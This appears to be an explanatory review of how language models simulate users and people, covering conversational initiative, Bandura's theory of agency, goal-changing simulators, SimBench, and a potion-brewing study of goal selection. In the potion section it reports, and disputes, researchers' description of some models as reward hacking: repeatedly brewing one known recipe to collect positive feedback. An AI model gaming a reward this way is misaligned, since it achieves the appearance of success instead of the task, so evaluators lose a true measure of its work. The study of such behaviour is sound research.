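# Human agency and initiative as a test of language models that simulate people

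## Simulated users, and who leads a conversation

Human simulation is the use of language models to reproduce what people say, choose or do. For example, models answer surveys, shop in mock stores and describe symptoms to a doctor. Most often, a model plays the user in a conversation with an AI assistant, so that developers can test or train the assistant without recruiting people. A model in this role is called a user simulator or simulated user. Real users have their own aims in a conversation. They raise new topics, withhold information, argue, change their minds and leave. One test of a simulated user is how well it reproduces this behavior.

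### Why developers test on simulated users

An assistant that books flights or writes software works over many turns, so testing it requires someone who can respond to what it has just done. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting people for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues at Cambridge reported that a typical training run for a tourist-information system used 60,000 simulated dialogues, while their trial with human subjects had 40 people and 160 dialogues.

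Simulation also lets researchers test every assistant with the same customer and the same problem. The repetition is only approximate because a language model's wording varies from run to run, so Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times in *ARGUS*. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, add that simulators supply training data where real conversations are scarce or sensitive. They also argue that a simulator can be useful without being perfect, and that a perfect one would probably be as hard to build as human-level AI.

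### How a prompted simulator works

The usual simulated user is a prompted simulator, an ordinary assistant model that a developer has instructed to play a user. A typical setting is τ-bench, a test in which an AI customer-service agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. The developer first writes an intent, which describes the user's goal, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle with some constraints, and then adds it to the model's instructions along with a few rules of conduct. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) prints a set of instructions that tells the model, in a few sentences, to act as a realistic user, stay in character, keep its replies natural and concise, and fit the description of the user that follows.

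Then the conversation runs as a loop. At each turn the simulator reads the intent, the conversation so far and the assistant's latest message, and writes the next user message. Zheng and colleagues express this as

uₜ ~ π(uₜ | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where G is the user's goal, Hₜ₋₁ the earlier conversation, aₜ the assistant's latest message and uₜ the user message that the model π samples in reply. They call such a simulator stateless. It keeps no separate record of which parts of the goal it has already raised, and has to work that out again from the transcript every time. The formula also has a consequence for initiative: this user writes one message for each message from the assistant. It cannot send two in a row, or go quiet and come back the next day.

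A simulated conversation needs a way to end. *Controllable User Simulation* instructs the model to write only a fixed termination word once it has reached its goal or the conversation has run its course. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses a template in which the model must decide whether to stop before it writes each further message. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also cap each conversation at 30 user turns. After the conversation ends, τ-bench uses a program to compare the final state of the airline's or shop's database with the expected outcome and record a pass or a fail. Some tests also have a model rate the conversation in the user's place. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats this rating as a separate role from writing the user's turns.

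User simulators are older than language models of this kind. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) traces simulators learned from data back to 1997. In the simplest of them, the user's next move depended only on the system's last one, and *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) notes that this made the users incoherent. Schatzmann and colleagues gave their user a goal and an agenda, a stack of things still to say, with hand-written rules for updating it. A user looking for a central bar that serves beer starts with three facts to state, three details to request and, at the bottom of the stack, a goodbye. If the system offers a wine bar, a correction goes on top. By 2016 researchers were replacing such rules with neural networks trained on recorded dialogues, and by 2024, the year of τ-bench, they were prompting general-purpose language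 models. Zheng and colleagues have since revived the agenda by having a language model add and remove items on an explicit stack before it writes each message. Others build trained simulators by training a model's weights on what real users wrote. A recent example is UserLM-2.0, in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026).

### Who holds the initiative

Initiative is control over where a conversation goes next, and it can pass from one speaker to the other. Researchers developed rules for tracking it turn by turn in conversations between people. In 1988 Whittaker and Stenton, in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, analysed 450 turns from four telephone calls in which clients asked an expert for help with software faults. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, then applied the same rules to 1,862 turns from those calls,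 a radio programme on personal finance, and sessions in which an instructor talked an apprentice through building a plastic water pump. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) credits them with the first systematic study of mixed initiative, in which each side leads some of the time.

The method sorts utterances by purpose more than by grammar. An assertion states a fact, a question seeks information and a command tries to get something done. A prompt, in this older sense of the word, is an "okay" or "uh-huh" with no content of its own. Control depends on the type:

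| Utterance | Who holds control |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The speaker, unless it responds to a question |
| Command | The speaker |
| Question | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or a command |
| Prompt | The listener |

If a turn contains several utterances, only the last one determines who is leading. Whittaker and Stenton reasoned that the person who asks a question is leading, not the person who answers it, and that a question right after another question or a command is usually a request for clarification. A speaker who says only "okay" has passed up the chance to lead.

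Speakers often give up control, either with a prompt or by repeating or summing up what they have already said. Otherwise the listener takes it, which Walker and Whittaker count as an interruption even if nobody talks over the speaker. How evenly people share control depends on the task. Experts held it for 51 per cent of turns in the support calls and 60 per cent in the finance programme, but instructors held it for 91 per cent in the pump sessions. Even there, the apprentices took over when a part would not fit, and they made 73 per cent of the interruptions. According to Whittaker and Stenton, listeners interrupt when they believe the speaker has a fact wrong or is missing one, when they expect the plan to fail or know that a step is already done, and when something is ambiguous. On that account, a listener who has no view of the facts or the plan has little reason to interrupt.

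Behaviour is reactive when the other speaker's last turn calls for it, such as answering a question, and proactive when it doesn't, such as making a new demand, changing the subject or leaving. This distinction is close to the one between following and leading, but a speaker can react and still lead. If an agent asks "how can I help?" and the customer states a request, the customer is reacting, but now has control because the request is a command.

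### One flight change, twice

In the following invented exchange, a customer wants to move a Friday flight to Sunday. The intent and the first three turns are the same in both versions.

| Turn | A customer who only answers | Control | A customer who does more | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant asks how it can help | Assistant | Assistant asks how it can help | Assistant |
| 2 | Customer tells it to move the flight to Sunday | Customer | Customer tells it to move the flight to Sunday | Customer |
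| 3 | Assistant asks for the booking number | Customer | Assistant asks for the booking number | Customer |
| 4 | Customer gives the number | Assistant | Customer gives no number, and says the airline had already moved the Friday flight by three hours | Customer |
| 5 | Assistant asks whether a morning or an evening flight is better | Assistant | Assistant says that a change of date costs $60 | Assistant |
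| 6 | Customer answers that morning is better | Assistant | Customer refuses to pay, and tells it to add a free checked bag as well | Customer |
| 7 | Assistant mentions a $60 fee and asks whether to go ahead | Assistant | Assistant asks how heavy the bag is | Customer |
| 8 | Customer says yes | Assistant | Customer says another airline will do, and closes the chat | Customer |

The customer who only answers has control for two turns. These are the request, which came straight from the intent, and the assistant's question about it, which counts as a clarification. After that the assistant leads, and a web form could have collected the same answers. The other customer has control for six of the eight turns, withholding the number at turn 4, objecting and adding a demand at turn 6, and leaving at turn 8. The first conversation tests whether an assistant can ask sensible questions in a sensible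 order, while the second tests whether it can work out if the earlier delay entitles the customer to a free change, deal with a demand outside the original task, and notice that it is about to lose the booking.

Many real people would behave like the first customer. In the support calls, clients led while they explained the fault and the expert led once the repair was under way, and the first customer's conversation follows roughly the same pattern. One compliant conversation is therefore no evidence of a bad simulation. It would be stronger evidence if a simulator produced only compliant customers over hundreds of conversations.

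The rules are also coarse. If the second customer had asked at turn 4 what the change would cost instead of bringing up the delay, control would go to the assistant because the customer's question followed another question. But the customer would still have withheld the booking number. Walker and Whittaker also excluded openings and closings when they calculated how often control changed hands, so that part of their data cannot show how people leave conversations.

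### Simulators that are passive by design

Developers often want a simulated user that only reacts, because if a simulated customer strays from its task, the developers can't tell from the score whether the assistant or the customer failed. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests, including τ-bench, for treating the user as "a passive information provider". Their simulated user can use tools, for instance to switch off airplane mode on a mock phone, but only when the assistant asks. This made it more reliable, with an error rate of 16 per cent in telecom tasks, against 40 per cent for τ-bench's simulated user in retail tasks.

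*MultiVerse* (2026) goes further and makes a "lazy, passive" persona the default in its instructions. Unless the scenario specifies otherwise, the simulated user may correct the assistant but need not, and in ambiguous situations it should prefer silence or a short acknowledgement. A short acknowledgement counts as a prompt under the 1988 rules, so the assistant stays in control.

Schatzmann and colleagues had an explicit setting for the simulated user's "level of initiative", which was the number of items the user took off the agenda in one turn. They advised keeping it mostly low. Even a high setting only got the user through the same agenda faster, since the goal came from a random generator and could change only in a few fixed ways, such as dropping a constraint. More recently, *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who ask for unavailable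 services, digress, grow impatient and send incomplete messages, while still supplying everything the task requires. Leading assistants did markedly worse with them. Such users are much harder to deal with than a passive one, but the developer chooses what kind of trouble they cause.

### Three things called agency

Some researchers use "agency", or similar words, for an assistant that acts without being asked. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, give the example of an email in which John suggests a meeting. A reactive assistant waits to be told to schedule the meeting, while a proactive one notices the email and offers to schedule it. The assistant takes the initiative, and the user accepts or refuses. This work also involves simulated users. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), they move through mock phone apps so that the assistant has activity to respond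 to.

Other work examines whether an assistant protects its user's agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". It tests assistants on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. In the value manipulation test, for example, a simulated user states an odd preference, perhaps for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. The assistant does well if it respects the preference instead of steering the user towards the benefit.

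The benchmark has 3,000 such messages, all written by a language model. A second model scores each reply, starting at ten points and deducting for faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why adding variables lowers a measure of fit, but asks not to have it explained directly. A reply loses seven points for giving the full answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment to try and kept all ten points, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero. Across 25 models, Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that the scores depend on debatable judgements about what supports a person. For example, an experienced user may well prefer a quick answer with some guesswork to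 a clarifying question. The researchers advise against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard.

In human simulation, agency means the simulated person's capacity to form aims, act on them, and keep, revise or drop them for their own reasons. HumanAgencyBench uses simulated users but does not test this capacity. Each user sends a single message and never sees the reply, so they cannot object to it or leave the conversation. An agency gap is a measured difference between real and simulated people in forming, pursuing, revising or dropping aims. Researchers have to observe both groups doing comparable tasks to find one.

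## What it would mean for a model to simulate human agency

The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura (2007), in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, wrote that to be an agent is to influence one's own functioning and life circumstances intentionally. He named intentionality, forethought, self-reactiveness and self-reflectiveness as the four core properties of agency. The airline customer who wants to move a Friday flight can illustrate all four.

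Intentionality means forming intentions, which include plans and strategies for carrying them out. The customer might decide to bring up the airline's own delay before asking for the change, because the delay strengthens the case. Forethought means setting goals and letting expected outcomes guide what one does now, so a customer who would pay $60 if pressed might keep quiet about it. Self-reactiveness concerns personal standards. People do what gives them self-worth and avoid what brings censure, so the customer doesn't lie about having a funeral to attend to get the fee waived, even if it would probably work. Self-reflectiveness is the capacity to examine one's own abilities, thinking and pursuits, and to correct course. After arguing for twenty minutes, the customer may realise that the trip isn't worth the effort.

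Ten years later, Bandura (2017), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, named only three main properties, with action plans now part of forethought. He also explained how a goal can affect behaviour. A future state cannot cause anything because it does not exist yet, but people's present picture of the goal guides what they do.

These processes happen inside a person, so a transcript gives only indirect evidence of them. A customer who gives no booking number may be withholding it or may have missed the question. People with the same goal also behave differently. When told that the fee stands, one customer asks for a supervisor and another closes the chat. In the 2007 paper, Bandura treats belief in one's own efficacy as the foundation of agency, because people who doubt that their efforts will work soon stop trying.

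Bandura contrasted his account with theories in which inner machinery turns inputs into behaviour, and he objected that such theories leave people with no agency. He counted connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's language models, among these theories. He was objecting to networks as an explanation of people, so his objection does not settle whether they can reproduce what people do.

### Four levels of simulated agency

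A simulation can reproduce only some of this behaviour. The table separates four levels, and its last column gives a simpler way to produce the same line in a transcript for each.

| Level | What the flight customer does | A cheaper way to get the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted moves | Brings up a checked bag that nobody asked about | An instruction to digress now and then |
| Holding to a goal | Still refuses the fee after the agent has explained it three times | An instruction never to give in |
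| Revising or dropping a goal | Hears about the fee and decides to keep the Friday flight | A script that changes the goal at turn 5 |
| Forming a goal | Comes to check the baggage allowance and ends up wanting a different trip | A random draw from a list of goals |

The levels don't strictly build on each other. A simulator can digress without having a goal, and the customer who only answered questions held to a goal without making any unprompted moves. Holding to a goal also conflicts with revising it. Developers of trained simulators measure how well the simulated user keeps to its intent, but a user who never departs from it will keep arguing about $60 until the conversation ends.

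A single transcript cannot show which level a simulator has reached, because simpler alternatives can produce the same transcript. A better test is to change the circumstances and run the conversation again. If the customer gave up Sunday because of the fee, they should hold on to Sunday when the fee is waived, whereas a script that drops the goal at turn 5 will drop it with or without the fee.

### A process that changes the goal

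In the formula for a prompted simulator, π(uₜ | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ), the goal G has no time index because it is the same at every turn. A description of a person needs a second process, which can change the goal before the person speaks:

Gₜ ~ ρ(Gₜ | Gₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ)

uₜ ~ π(uₜ | Gₜ, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here ρ is the process that keeps, revises or drops the goal, and zₜ stands for everything else that affects the goal, such as the person's standards, their bank balance or a text from a friend that arrives during the chat. The prompted simulator is the special case in which ρ always returns the goal unchanged. Unprompted moves depend mainly on π, while revising a goal depends on ρ. Forming a goal requires either a ρ that can produce a goal nobody listed in advance or a source for the first goal, G₀. A person's first goal comes from their life, and a simulator's usually comes from the developer.

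A language model could in principle do both jobs at once. Even with a fixed goal in its instructions, it might write that it will keep the Friday flight after all. But at the next turn the original goal is still in the instructions, and only the model's own last message shows that the goal no longer applies. Benchmark designers also tend to count such a change as a fault. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), the simulated user works through a queue of scheduled changes to its goals. An audit of 100 of its messages found 96 per cent fidelity, and the paper treats the rarity of invented changes of intent as a strength of the simulator.

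Some simulators have a version of ρ. In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues gave their simulated user one probability for choosing what to say and another for updating the goal. The goal stayed constant while the user spoke and could change only in response to the system, depending on simple conditions such as whether the system had failed to find a matching venue. The user could therefore lower its demands after a failed search, but could not change them on its own.

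Since then, designers have mostly decided in advance when the user will change course. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, compare eight earlier benchmarks in which the user's goal changes. Six change the goal on a schedule, and two change it when the assistant completes or fails part of the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) takes a task with a known answer, makes it the user's final intent, and builds a conversation in which the simulated user appears to change their mind several times before arriving at it.

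Zhang and colleagues let the conversation itself trigger the change. Their formula is

Iₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | Iₜ, bₜ, qₜ)

where Iₜ is the current intent, bₜ the patience the user has left and qₜ the assistant's question, if it asked one. A question about colour, for instance, may prompt the user to reconsider the colour, and the user doesn't announce the new preference in full. This is closer to how people behave. However, the new intent always comes from a set of alternatives that the researchers have already checked, and a rule-based program decides whether to switch. The language model only works out which requirement a question concerns and puts the program's answer into words. Patience works in a similar way. Each question uses some up, and each rejected proposal uses more. When too little is left, the assistant can no longer ask and has to act on what it knows, so lost patience restricts the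 assistant where a real user might have left.

These designs make tests possible to score. Marking an assistant right or wrong requires knowing the correct final booking, which nobody has worked out for a goal that the simulated user has just invented. Tests in which simulated users form their own goals would therefore need a different kind of scoring, such as having people judge the whole conversation.

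Other researchers have added a way to track progress toward the goal. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025), a language model splits the goal into parts and updates the status of each part after every turn, for example from incomplete to attempted to complete. This addresses the simulator's tendency to lose track of its progress, but the goal itself does not change. *COGENT* (2026), which simulates people using a desktop computer, has explicit, editable parts for perception, memory, the user's state and the choice of action. A process for changing goals would fit naturally into a design like this.

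*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) gives a more general formula for a simulated person, f : (m, s) ↦ a, in which an incoming message m and a state s produce an action a. The simulated person acts only when a message arrives, but this doesn't rule out agency, because the message could be a clock tick and the state could include a goal that changes. How well the formula simulates human agency depends on how closely the changes to the state resemble those in a person.

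### What language models learn about people's aims

A simulator could leave changes of goal to the language model instead of relying on a developer's schedule, if the model has learned enough about people's aims. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models do learn something about these aims. According to Andreas, a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, and this representation then affects what the model writes, much as a writer's intentions affect what the writer writes.

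The argument rests on a picture of where text comes from. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I)

The model sees only U during training. But after the claim that rutabagas are sentient, the text will probably continue the way someone who believes it would write. A model that keeps track of the likely writer therefore predicts better than one that doesn't.

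Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network on them without labelling the author types. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with type A, 33 per cent with type B and the rest only with type O. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. Setting that state to the type A average made the network write type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

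The evidence from real text comes from separate experiments on intentions, beliefs and desires. For intentions, researchers studied a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was praising or complaining, and controlled the tone of new reviews by fixing its value. For beliefs, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker so that the beaker was empty, and the model never then wrote an instruction to pour it out. For desires, Andreas cites a test of questions that people on the internet often get wrong. A model answered roughly 38 per cent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent with a prompt that described a careful Professor Smith, and below 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

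This is fairly good evidence that a model can adopt someone's outlook and keep to it for a while, but weaker evidence that it can simulate changes of goal. The Professor Smith prompt stated the goal, and none of these experiments had a writer whose aims changed partway through. The beaker experiment comes closest, since the model had to track changes during the text, but these were changes in facts about the world. Still, people often change their minds in stories and chat logs, and a model that predicts such text well should learn something about when they do.

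Andreas's account also suggests how a model might form a goal. A model that starts with no text has no commitment to any belief. Each word it samples narrows down who could be speaking, and later words have to fit. The model can therefore arrive by chance at an aim that nobody gave it, with common aims more likely than rare ones. This may be enough for simulating a crowd of users, where the aims need to occur in realistic proportions. It is less convincing for simulating an individual. A real customer wants Sunday because a friend's wedding is on Saturday, while the model may settle on Sunday first and invent the wedding when the assistant asks.

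Andreas cautioned that the experiments show only "narrow slices" of beliefs and goals. One obstacle Andreas named was that a person's full state would not fit into the few thousand tokens, or word pieces, that models could then read at once. Models can now read far more, so this obstacle has largely gone.

### Simulating an agent and being one

Andreas attributes beliefs to the author a language model is simulating, and does not say that the model itself is an agent. The encyclopedia network's articles contradict each other, so it has no single view of its world, but in the right internal state it writes like a type A author.

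A user simulator has the same two layers: the customer who wants to fly on Sunday and the assistant model that writes the customer's lines. The two need not be equally strong-willed. A very compliant model could in principle write a stubborn customer, just as a mild novelist can write a tyrant. In practice, however, a model trained to be agreeable may write customers who are agreeable too.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that language models do not have human linguistic agency. They work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which treats language as something living bodies do together. On this view, language use has three features that models lack. The first is a body, whose needs are ultimately why people converse. The second is participation. Speakers jointly steer a conversation and repair it when it goes wrong, and Birhane and McGann cite a finding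 that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. The third is having something at stake. A speaker can lose face, a friend or a job, whereas ChatGPT risks nothing when it produces text.

Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the vocabulary people use to get past automated moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People invented these words because they urgently needed to keep talking about subjects that the platforms were suppressing, and others understood the words because they shared that need. Birhane and McGann accept that a model might swap words this way if prompted, but doubt that it would do so spontaneously. They add that if models felt any such need, the models would already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

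The last point is a prediction about behaviour, so experiments that let models choose their own goals can test it directly. Passivity in an ordinary chat is weak evidence for it, because developers train assistants to answer what users ask, which would explain the passivity whether or not a body is necessary. Some of the paper's other evidence comes from early products, including a ChatGPT session from April 2023 that lost its thread and a study in which the same 25 jokes made up over 90 per cent of the 1,008 that ChatGPT produced. Later models may well do better on both, but the argument about stakes does not depend on these examples.

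The critique is harder to answer where Birhane and McGann point out that text leaves out much of what people do with language, including pauses, tone and what they choose not to say. This is a practical problem for user simulation, because a chat log shows that a customer stopped writing but usually not whether the customer was satisfied, fed up or called away. A model trained on such logs can learn when people tend to leave without learning why, and it needs those reasons to predict what they would do with a better assistant.

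### Whether simulation requires agency

Reproducing a person's behaviour is enough for testing an assistant, because the assistant receives only the user's messages, silences and departures. If a simulated user produced these with the same probabilities as a real person in every situation the assistant could create, the assistant would get the same score with either, whether or not anything was at stake for the simulator.

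This condition is difficult to meet because it covers "every situation". Developers test new assistants, which do things that no earlier assistant did, so the simulator must respond plausibly to offers and mistakes that are not in any log. A person can do this because they know what they want and can work out whether an unfamiliar offer would help them get it. A model that has learned only the surface pattern of complaints has no such basis for judging the offer. Good simulation may therefore require some working equivalent of aims, and of reasons for changing them, even if it does not require a body or real stakes. If Andreas is right, a model may already have such an equivalent, but experiments are needed to find out how far it extends.

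Birhane and McGann would not accept matching text as proof of agency, because they hold that fluent word production is the wrong kind of evidence. They may be right, but a developer who wants to know whether an assistant will lose bookings doesn't need to settle that question. It matters more to a social scientist who wants to explain why people give up, because two different processes can make the same number of people do so.

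### Scoring agency in conversation

Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to score dialogue using Bandura's theory in *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks*. They recruited 33 interior designers and put them in pairs to choose a chair for a room. Each designer saw the room, wrote down an initial preference and then discussed the design by text chat for up to 30 minutes. The 83 conversations yielded 454 snippets, each about one component such as the legs or the colour. Scoring both designers in each snippet gave 908 cases.

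The overall agency score came from a questionnaire in which the designers said who had influenced each component. A designer scored high if they had mainly determined the component, medium if both had, and low if the other designer had. Separately, annotators rated four features of what each designer wrote. Sharma and colleagues attribute these features to Bandura, although only intentionality matches his list. Forethought is missing, perhaps because it is hard to see in a few lines of chat. "Motivation" here means giving reasons.

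| Feature | What counted as strong | Strong | Moderate | None | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Stating a clear preference | 539 | 175 | 194 | – |
| Motivation | Giving evidence for one's own preference | 276 | 158 | 474 | – |
| Self-efficacy | Pursuing a preference for several turns after an objection | 29 | 46 | 63 | 770 |
| Self-regulation | Changing to a new preference on one's own, or compromising | 58 | 61 | 25 | 764 |

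Self-efficacy corresponds roughly to holding to a goal, and self-regulation to revising one. Most snippets contain no evidence about either because nobody objected. When designers had to defend a preference, they gave it up at once in 63 of 138 cases and held out for several turns in only 29. A simulated person who never yields would be a poor match for these designers. But they were colleagues who had to agree on a chair, and customers disputing a fee may be more stubborn.

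Designers with high agency over a component expressed strong intentionality 26.5 per cent more often than those with low agency, and in a regression on all four features intentionality had a significant effect. Designers also tended to be unhappy with components they hadn't influenced. They had low agency over 42.7 per cent of the components that dissatisfied them and high agency over 26.3 per cent. The annotators agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.42 for self-regulation to 0.53 for intentionality.

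Sharma and colleagues then had language models design chairs with each other in six-turn conversations, and automatically scored each model's agency from 0 to 2. GPT-4 scored highest, at 1.11, and five other models scored between 0.91 and 1.04. But GPT-3's score rose to 1.22 when its prompt included examples from the human snippets that showed the most agency. Thirteen designers who chatted with different versions of GPT-3 also judged this version to have the most agency.

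These results show that a prompt can make a model argue for a preference, but not that the model has one to begin with. The researchers gave each model a preference from the human data and told it to believe in that preference whatever the human wanted, whereas the human designers had formed theirs by looking at the room. The automatic scores also vary in reliability. On self-regulation, the best classifier scored 31.2 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, which is below the 32.6 from random guessing. The scores for how well models revised their preferences therefore carry almost no information.

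### Why SimBench cannot register initiative

Most large comparisons of models with people use surveys and experiments instead of conversations. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of this kind, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and public opinion in more than 130 countries. Every item is a multiple-choice question, and the model has to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score is

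S = 100 × (1 − Σ|Pᵢ − Qᵢ| / Σ|Pᵢ − Uᵢ|)

where P is the human distribution of answers, Q the model's prediction and U a uniform guess that gives every answer the same share. Suppose 80 per cent of people would divert a runaway train and 20 per cent would do nothing. A uniform guess is off by 30 points on each answer. A model that predicts 70 and 30 per cent is off by 10 on each, and scores 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the uniform guess scores zero.

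The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which Hu and colleagues later called "meaningful but modest". Larger models did better. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, raised scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowered them on questions where people are most divided. A model that favours the most common answer may also give most of its simulated users the most common aim.

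More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though it raises doubt about whether larger models would solve the problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tests Chiron, a model adapted to predict human behaviour, on 15 social science studies that were not in its training data. Chiron's error on the distribution of answers was 0.0755, compared with 0.1248 to 0.1638 for the other models. Three frontier models distorted the human results more than the much smaller model Chiron was built from. In one study, the frontier models' simulated participants showed no variation within a condition.

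A model could get a perfect score on SimBench without simulating any initiative. Hu and colleagues chose questions "free from multi-turn or contingent interactions" to compare models on equal terms. Each item has one question and a fixed list of answers, with nothing before or after. In the formula for a person, the history is empty, the process ρ never runs, and u can only be one of the options. A participant who wanted to ask who was on the track, object to the question or abandon the survey would have no way to show it.

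Hu and colleagues asked most of the models, the instruction-tuned ones, to state percentages for the whole group, such as 30 per cent for one option and 70 per cent for another. These models forecast the group's answers without simulating any person in it, as a good pollster could. The score depends only on P, Q and U, so two models with identical forecasts get identical scores, even if one would write a customer who haggles and walks out and the other a customer who agrees to everything. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out multi-turn interaction and cannot assess how well models simulate changing preferences.

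## What models do when they may choose their own goals

Studying how participants choose goals requires a task that lets them choose, which SimBench does not. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models with 175 human participants on such a task, originally designed for people.

### Six potions

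The task is an alchemy game. On each trial, the player picks one of six potions to brew and then chooses its ingredients in order, and the flask either fills or stays empty. Each potion has one correct recipe, which the player must find by trial and error. The player can see whether a potion needs two ingredients (easy) or four (hard). A random guess is right one time in 12 for the easy potions and one time in 24 for the hard ones.

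The game assigned the potions for the first 12 trials. Players then chose freely for 144 trials and took a surprise test on every potion. Participants earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so those who learned them did so largely because they wanted to. Each model played 50 games in a text version, with a record of all earlier trials in each prompt. Four of the five models were general-purpose. The fifth was Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

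Molinaro and colleagues measured how widely a player spread their choices with the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of free choices that went to potion i. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and one who picks all six equally often scores about 1.79. The table gives averages.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
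| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Same potion as on the previous trial | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Easy potion chosen | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Correct recipe, free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipe, surprise test on the six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

People tried nearly all the recipes, typically learning them one by one and then practicing them in rotation, though some learned far more than others. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Their success rate was higher than people's until they were tested on the other five recipes.

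Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to collect positive feedback. The label is debatable, because the prompt did not define success. The models were asked which potion they would like to create, and naming the only one they knew how to make is a reasonable answer, although people did not answer that way.

In all 50 games, the potion Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose most often was the first one on the list, and it kept choosing that potion while almost never getting it right. Easy potions made up 62 per cent of its choices, which resembles the human figure only because it is an average across games. In most games it chose almost entirely easy potions or almost entirely hard ones, presumably depending on which kind was listed first.

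Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, repeating potions and choosing easy ones at rates not significantly different from theirs. However, it scored near-perfectly on the test at the end of nearly every game, whereas people's scores varied widely. When Molinaro and colleagues combined all their measures, every model was further from the most similar human than people were from one another.

People also searched more systematically than the models. Many tried the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, first with second, first with third and so on, which meant they only had to remember their last attempt. People made about 13 of these ordered attempts each, while no model averaged more than four. The models had less need of this method because they were given the full record of past trials, but they became no more systematic when the researchers cut that record to as little as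 the last 12 trials.

### Asking the model to be a student

In the results so far, the models were not told to imitate a person. In a further condition, Molinaro and colleagues told three models that they were university students taking part in a psychology study for course credit, and asked them to answer "as a typical participant would". GPT-5's entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and Qwen3's stayed at 0.20. Gemini changed more but overshot, going through all six potions in a fixed rotation about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

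The prompt's wording in this condition may partly explain the lack of variety between games, because all fifty requests were for a typical participant. It doesn't explain GPT-5's lack of variety within a game, though, since a typical participant spread their choices over most of the potions in a single game.

Telling the models to think step by step had mixed effects. GPT-5's success rate rose to 99 per cent and its entropy fell to 0.04, so its behaviour became even less varied. Qwen3's behaviour became more varied, with an entropy of 0.73, but stayed far less varied than people's. The text format did not cause the gap. GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a web browser, played on a rebuilt version of the website that people had used, and often kept choosing the same potion even when it failed.

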